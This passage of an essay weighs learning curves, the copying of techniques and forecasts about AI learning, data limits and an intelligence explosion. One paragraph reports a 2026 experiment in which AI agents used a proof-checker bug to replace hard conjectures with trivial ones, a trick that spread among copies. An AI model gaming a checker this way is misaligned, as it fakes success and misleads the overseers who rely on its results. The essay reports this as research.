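Copiers who have working plans and machines still have to learn to make the product cheaply. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar patterns for many other products and call this regularity Wright's law or the learning curve. If the first unit costs C and each doubling reduces the unit cost to a fraction p of what it was, then

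cost of unit n = C × p^(log₂ n).

On an 80% curve, p is 0.8, so each doubling cuts the unit cost by a fifth.

| Total units built | Doublings | Cost of the latest unit, as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 64% |
| 32 | 5 | about 33% |
| 1,024 | 10 | about 11% |

The saving from each extra unit shrinks quickly. After making 1,024 units, a company would have to reach a total of about 8,800 to halve its cost per unit again. This makes it hard for a newcomer to compete with an experienced producer, and seems to support the view that nothing can replace years of practice.

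Under this formula, a learner that gained more from each unit and followed a 70% curve would reach the same 11% after about 76 units instead of 1,024. That would be a very large lead in sample efficiency, but the learner would still have to make the 76 units.

But the curve shows only that cost falls as output grows, not that experience causes the fall. A factory that has made more units has usually been open longer and bought better equipment. Low prices can also increase demand, so falling costs may be partly responsible for the growth in output. Wartime production is a better test because governments ordered weapons and ships for military reasons, whether or not costs were falling. Growing experience seems to explain only about half of the fall in the cost of military products during the Second World War, and the rest followed a general trend over time.

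The best-known wartime case is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers. Economists had long used it to show how quickly workers learn from practice. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went back to the original records and added data on the yards' investment in buildings and equipment. This changed the estimated rate of learning, because some of the gains credited to experience had come from investment. He also found evidence that the yards had raised productivity partly by lowering the quality of the ships.

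If experience accounts for only half of the proportional fall in cost, much less of an established producer's lead comes from practice. On the 80% curve, experience alone would reduce the unit cost to about 33% of its starting level after ten doublings, instead of 11%. A newcomer could get much of the remaining reduction by buying modern equipment, without building any ships first. This weakens the claim that practice is irreplaceable, but it doesn't mean that intelligence can replace practice, because the newcomer still has to pay for the equipment and wait for it.

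The Liberty ships also provide some evidence against rapid forgetting. Earlier researchers had concluded that shipyards quickly lost what they had learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimates that the losses were much smaller and may have been zero. The yards were working throughout the war, whereas the makers of Fogbank had stopped for years, so this finding doesn't contradict the Fogbank case.

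### Copying an AI model

An AI model is much easier to copy than a laser. Everything it learned in training is in its parameters, including skills that nobody could put into words. Anyone who has the file can copy the model exactly, which no shipyard has been able to do with its workers' skills. Copying takes only as long as transferring the file, and running the copy requires only suitable computers.

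Most rivals don't have the file, however. Developers of open models publish their parameters, while developers of closed models keep them secret. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate reflects how quickly other developers can reproduce a closed model's abilities without copying its parameters.

Part of this speed may come from distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs so that it learns to give similar answers. They don't need to know how the other model was trained, just as an apprentice can copy a movement that the master cannot explain. A closed model can also produce millions of examples, while a physicist with a working laser can host only a limited number of visitors.

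The estimate doesn't show how much distillation contributes, because developers of open models also read published research, hire experienced staff and run their own experiments. They already have much of the equipment and skill that Gilli and Gilli consider essential for copying. A company starting from nothing would take much longer than four months.

The four-month lag may also understate how far behind the open models are. Companies sometimes use a closed model internally for months before they release it, so an estimate based on release dates leaves out part of their lead. A distilled model may match the original on common benchmarks but do worse on unusual tasks. The lag also can't be compared directly with Mansfield's 70%, because he measured how long the copier worked on the product, not how long after the original the copy appeared.

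### What a machine would still have to find out

An AI system could avoid several obstacles that slowed people trying to copy a technique. One is the shortage of experts. Demand for talks and visits was so great that one of the TEA laser's inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and his research stopped completely. If an AI system had learned to build the laser, its developers could have run as many copies as they could afford and let every laboratory consult one.

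Teaching people is also slow. According to Gilli and Gilli, skilled shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90% of their peak productivity, and the hardest jobs in submarine design require a PhD and at least ten years' experience. A company that had trained one AI system to do such a job could copy that system instead of training more people. By storing its parameters, the company could also keep the skill through a period without orders or after its staff left.

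These advantages help to spread a skill after one system has acquired it, or to pool what many copies learn. They help much less with acquiring the skill. An AI system that had only the early articles on the TEA laser would lack the same information that the British physicists lacked. Machines that belong to competing companies also might not share their discoveries. Even after Collins told some of the British laboratories about useful progress elsewhere, they made no attempt to contact each other.

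A better reasoner could fill some of these gaps without a visit. Physicists already knew that a long wire has more inductance, which means it resists rapid changes in current more, so an AI system that simulated the circuit might have realized that the capacitor had to be close to the electrode. But theory could not settle everything. Somebody had to try banister rail to find out whether it would work for the electrodes. One of the physicists who developed the more advanced laser told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

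Cameras and sensors could capture some of what written reports omit, as videos did for the beginners in the Cambridge laboratory trial. A video of a working TEA laser would show where the capacitor sits, but not which property of the transformer mattered. An AI system might identify that property by comparing measurements from many lasers, if the owners agreed to share the data.

Materials and machine time would limit an AI system as they limit people, but how much they do so varies enormously between techniques. A laser that costs £2,000 and takes a few days to build allows many attempts, so an AI system with a few technicians might soon find the settings that nobody recorded. A foundry copying a turbine blade can make far fewer attempts.

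## Arguments about future learners and where their data would come from

Nobody has yet built an AI system that can learn any job as readily as a capable person. Several researchers expect one, reasoning from how people learn, what computers can already do, and how AI might speed up its own development. Their forecasts depend on whether anyone can build such a learner, whether it would get the data it needs, and whether existing data would be enough without new tests.

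### A superintelligent fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, who leads the start-up Safe Superintelligence, described a learner of this kind to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks today's models generalize "dramatically worse than people", and he illustrates this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second student to have the better career.

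Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then invent more. This could explain why a model that passes very hard exams may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when someone points out the second.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a head start in sight and movement. He thinks that at age five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, long before the ten hours of practice in which a teenager learns to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, and that machines could have one too.

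The human brain is good evidence that such a method is possible, but it doesn't show how hard the method is to find. Sutskever says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss publicly. He also warns that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the brain harder to match.

His comparison between models and people is partly out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has now needed fewer actions than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes generalization as occasional and hard to track, with each further task taking more resources to solve. Nobody has yet shown that models can learn ordinary jobs as efficiently as they learn grid games.

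Sutskever would call a system superintelligent if it could learn every job, even if it started without knowing any of them. He compares it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who becomes a programmer or a doctor and learns partly by trial and error. He expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, between about 2030 and 2045. His company has raised $3 billion to pursue its own technical approach, so he has a financial interest in the forecast.

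### What copies could share

Patel argues that a learner like this would become superintelligent even if it never improved its own design. Suppose a company puts 10,000 copies to work for a year, each in a different job. If the company can merge what they learn, it ends the year with one model that has a year's experience in each job.

Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that digital systems have for this kind of learning. A model can read several books in seconds and memorize large parts of the internet. Its developers can copy everything it has learned, and they can pause the model, restore it from a backup or move it to a faster machine. These advantages grow as computers improve, but a faster computer doesn't make a person read faster.

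Identical copies can directly share what they learn. Each copy works out how its parameters should change to do better on its own data, and the developers average these changes and apply the result to every copy. AI companies already train large models in much this way, with many chips working on different data at once. Copies can also exchange and study records of what they did.

Such records can mislead a learner. Genewein and colleagues point out that watching someone's decisions may not provide enough information to learn how to make them. Suppose a foundry engineer opens a vent whenever the furnace smells wrong. A video doesn't record the smell, so a learner that studies it sees the vent open for no apparent reason and may learn to open it at random.

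Mistakes and bad habits can spread between copies of an AI as easily as skills. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Many others soon did the same, although some objected and tried to alert the organizers.

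Sutskever expects less from copies than Patel does. He thinks research needs people who think differently, so additional copies of the same mind would add less and less. He also expects companies to specialize. If one company has spent heavily on making its AI excellent at litigation, others may prefer to work on something else. Patel replied that the first company to have the learner could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that it would not happen that way. Neither could point to a system that had merged lasting experience from many jobs.

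### Running out of text, and perhaps of concepts

Developers may run short of the material they have used to improve models so far, a problem Genewein and colleagues call the data wall. Models are growing faster than the supply of new text that would improve them, and one estimate is that developers will run out of high-quality text this decade. When developers repeatedly train models on text that earlier models wrote, without selecting or improving it, progress stalls and the models can get worse.

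One way round this is to let a model spend longer on each problem, keep its best answers and train the next model on them. AlphaZero improved in a similar way by playing against itself. The method requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, but a model that judges its own advice about casting may keep advice that is persuasive but wrong. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the data wall may slow progress without stopping it if developers can use more computing power to produce more data. Producing useful data this way is much more plausible for games and software than for foundry work.

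The abstraction barrier would be harder to overcome. According to this hypothesis, a model trained mainly on human writing can recombine the concepts people have recorded but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, bases it on a philosophical argument that computation cannot discover such concepts without a being whose experience connects symbols to the physical world.

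Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

This seems plausible, but it has the same weakness as the example of Archimedes, because the model would lack observations as well as concepts. By the time Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687, Kepler's laws and many of Brahe's observations were in print. A very good reasoner might have worked out Newton's law from them. It would have had much less reason to consider general relativity, since nobody had yet measured the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A better test would be to train a model on everything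 written before 1915 and ask it to explain that anomaly.

The mathematical results of 2026 provide mixed evidence. Xie's survey reported new devices, which count against a strict barrier. It found no major new theory, but the model, unlike mathematicians, had not been free to work for decades.

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways AI might get past the barrier. Large groups of AI systems might achieve far more than any one of them, even if each is limited to human concepts. Systems might also form new concepts by interacting with the world, as people do, but they could check those concepts only as fast as physical experiments can be run.

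### Could automated research find a better learner?

The most detailed argument that a shortage of data won't hold AI back for long is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that current methods would need millions of examples of every job. But it expects AI to take over AI research first. It counts this as having happened once a company could make as much progress with only AI researchers as with only human ones. The AI researchers would then develop a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and companies would use it to teach AI every other job.

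The argument relies on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the same algorithm can train another network to play Go. Engineers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savannah, and physicists now use it to study string theory.

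These examples show that a learning algorithm can work in a new field, but not all of them show that it can do so with little data. When Google researchers first applied a standard transformer to images in 2020, it did slightly worse than older image networks after training on about 1.3 million pictures. It overtook them only when trained on 14 million or more. Human learning is a better example, because people learn efficiently in many fields that their ancestors never encountered.

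There is less evidence that AI research is approaching such a method. Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved, and that better data may explain much of the progress people credit to better algorithms. EfficientZero needed no more practice than a person, but only at Atari games. Forethought also expects in-context learning to improve greatly, probably through models that carry forward internal "thoughts" instead of words. It considers this approach likely to work, but the research is unfinished.

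Large numbers of AI researchers could make up for some of this difficulty. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They also estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. Together they could do more thinking, but they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

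Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the search to need much less work. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a new kind of AI modelled on the brain will. He guesses that once this AI shows its first impressive results, reaching superintelligence will take at most 30 person-years of research. His main evidence is that the brain's design has to fit into a small genome. This suggests the design is fairly simple, but simple ideas can take a long time to find, as Byrnes points out about mathematical proofs.

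In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that AI researchers inside a data centre could recognize a better learner if they found one. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. His example is SWE-bench, a set of automatically graded programming tasks, where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that the graders accept. Reed argues that researchers need a varied set of real problems to judge a method for learning on the job.

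Forethought's best reply is that digital problems are already very varied. Researchers could develop a method on mathematics and coding, then test it on an online game, specialized accounting software and an old government computer system. If it worked on all of these, it would probably work on physical jobs too, and the researchers could check by trying a few. Similarly, people can learn accountancy even though it played no part in the evolution of human learning.

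This answers part of Reed's objection. But unlike foundry work, most digital tasks give quick feedback and let a learner start again after a mistake. A method that depends on quick feedback could pass every digital test and still fail in a foundry. Researchers could make some tests more realistic by adding random errors and delaying results, but they would have to know which difficulties to imitate.

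Forethought also admits that AI systems doing AI research might get worse at it as they succeed. Models learned how the transformer works from millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs written by people. When AI invents a replacement for the transformer, there will be no such material about it. A few technical papers won't be enough for a learner that needs many examples, so the AI systems would have to write a large and varied collection themselves, and models often learn less well from text written by AI. Forethought calls this problem the "paradigm tax".

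It predicts that the tax will delay progress without preventing acceleration. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If the tax adds 50% to each, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. But if the tax left the first time unchanged, doubled the second and quadrupled the third, all three would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear.

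Forethought expects a lack of data to keep slowing AI progress because each new technique starts with little or nothing written about it, but nobody has measured this slowdown for even one technique. It would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time AI needs to improve itself through better algorithms. It is less confident about computing power. If better algorithms need ever larger training runs, a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration altogether.

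### A thousand people with cameras

Suppose somebody does build a learner that needs no more data than a person. If everyone cooperated, Forethought estimates, companies could gather enough for each job in four months. A thousand people would record their screens and wear cameras on their heads, which Forethought says would produce 300 years of experience. The exact figure is

1,000 × 4/12 = 333 years,

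which is more than eight careers of 40 years each.

That would be plenty for a learner as good as a person, but none of the recordings would cover more than four months, so they would miss most consequences that appear later, such as a crack that shows a year after casting. Companies could fill some of this gap with old records, or by recording people at different stages of a long project. Skills that belong to one workplace are harder to cover, because recording a thousand people in a thousand workplaces provides only four months from each. Forethought accepts that an AI system would learn these skills more slowly, by following the one person who does the job.

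Reed argues that sample efficiency doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist. For most kinds of work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is what the programmer made. For example, Claude could write convincing advice about the card game Dominion, but Reed did not think Claude played it well. He compares this to learning chess from commentary instead of from games. The Kalamang results partly support his argument, since the models learned mostly from examples.

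The camera plan is a direct answer to this, and Reed admits in a footnote that it could work. AI companies could hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, or build their own factories. He still objects that this would be expensive and would tie AI's progress to the pace of the real economy. If a company paid 1,000 people in each job $5,000 for the recordings, one job would cost $5 million and a thousand jobs would cost $5 billion. The largest AI companies could afford that. Reed and Forethought therefore agree that AI needs data from real work, and disagree mainly about how long it would take to get.

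Many firms may refuse to provide their data. A firm's private data can protect it from competitors, and AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought replies that an AI company could pay more than the data are worth to the firm. Suppose the data bring the firm $100 million in future profits, but would earn an AI company $500 million across the whole industry. Any price between those amounts would leave both companies better off. But if the AI company needed data from five such firms to earn the $500 million, and each held out for $150 million, the total price would be $750 million and there would be no deal.

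Forethought's stronger reply is that a firm could have an AI system trained on its data for its own use only. Its competitors would then gain nothing, and firms without AI would find it hard to compete. However, this would prevent copies of the AI at different firms from pooling their experience, which is one of the main advantages of digital learners. Firms might also distrust the AI company, employees might resist training their own replacements, and privacy law might delay some uses of customers' data. Forethought guesses that AI would still learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid improvement in AI research.

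### What no recording contains

Recordings show how people do a job now. A thousand foundry workers could provide enough data to teach a learner to cast existing turbine blades, but none of them knows how long a blade made from an untried alloy will last. Forethought's plan is therefore a much stronger argument that AI could automate present work than that it could make new discoveries.

Reed thinks this problem extends well beyond laboratories. People often reveal what they want only when they have to choose, so some of the facts that determine whether a product succeeds don't exist until somebody tries to sell it. He compares a superintelligence just out of the data centre to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a strategy board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning, but his plans become useless within minutes because the other players do things he didn't expect.

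The comparison is a fair warning about simulation, but it doesn't rule out someone planning much better than Reed. Firms learn a lot about customers from past sales, and the superforecasters, without running any experiments, made better predictions than most people. Prediction becomes harder when rivals respond to what a firm does. Reed's example is military drones, where a designer would need reports from the front and the results of early prototypes that crash.

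The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI's effects on society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on their joint work, Narayanan separates the invention of an AI method from its use in products and the spread of those products. For example, language models came first, then code editors that use them, and then people who make simple apps with AI. He adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product based on it is useful, so developers have to learn that from real-world experience. According to a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, these later stages depend on people, so buying more chips isn't enough to speed them up.

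In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the argument from self-improvement by arguing that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. This is a strong point about approvals, customers and slow physical tests. But it is partly a recommendation, because they also think that many of the limits *should* be external. Governments and firms could choose to relax some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will eventually stop, and they say they don't know what would follow the world they describe.

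Byrnes thinks that people who see AI as a normal technology, and expect engineers to spend years adapting it to each new use, underestimate how much a general learner could do for itself. He argues that eight billion people share essentially one brain design, and a person who wants to become an industrial designer can work out how without anyone inventing a new brain. Someone can also learn to control an unfamiliar remote-operated robot within hours. An AI with the same ability would need no special engineering for each job. But people who become industrial designers usually study for years and learn from products that fail, so the comparison is better evidence that an AI could enter any field than that it could master one quickly.

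Proving that an AI system has learned a skill can take far longer than learning it. Suppose a system learned to drive in ten hours, like the teenager in Sutskever's example. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that the system was no more dangerous than that, a regulator would need about 300 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars each driving 200 miles a day would take 41 years to cover that distance.

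Ten thousand cars could do it in 150 days, and because they would all run the same system, each car's record would count as evidence about the others. Minor collisions are much more common than deaths, so they could give an earlier indication of how safe the cars are. But the company would first need permission to put 10,000 unproven cars on public roads.
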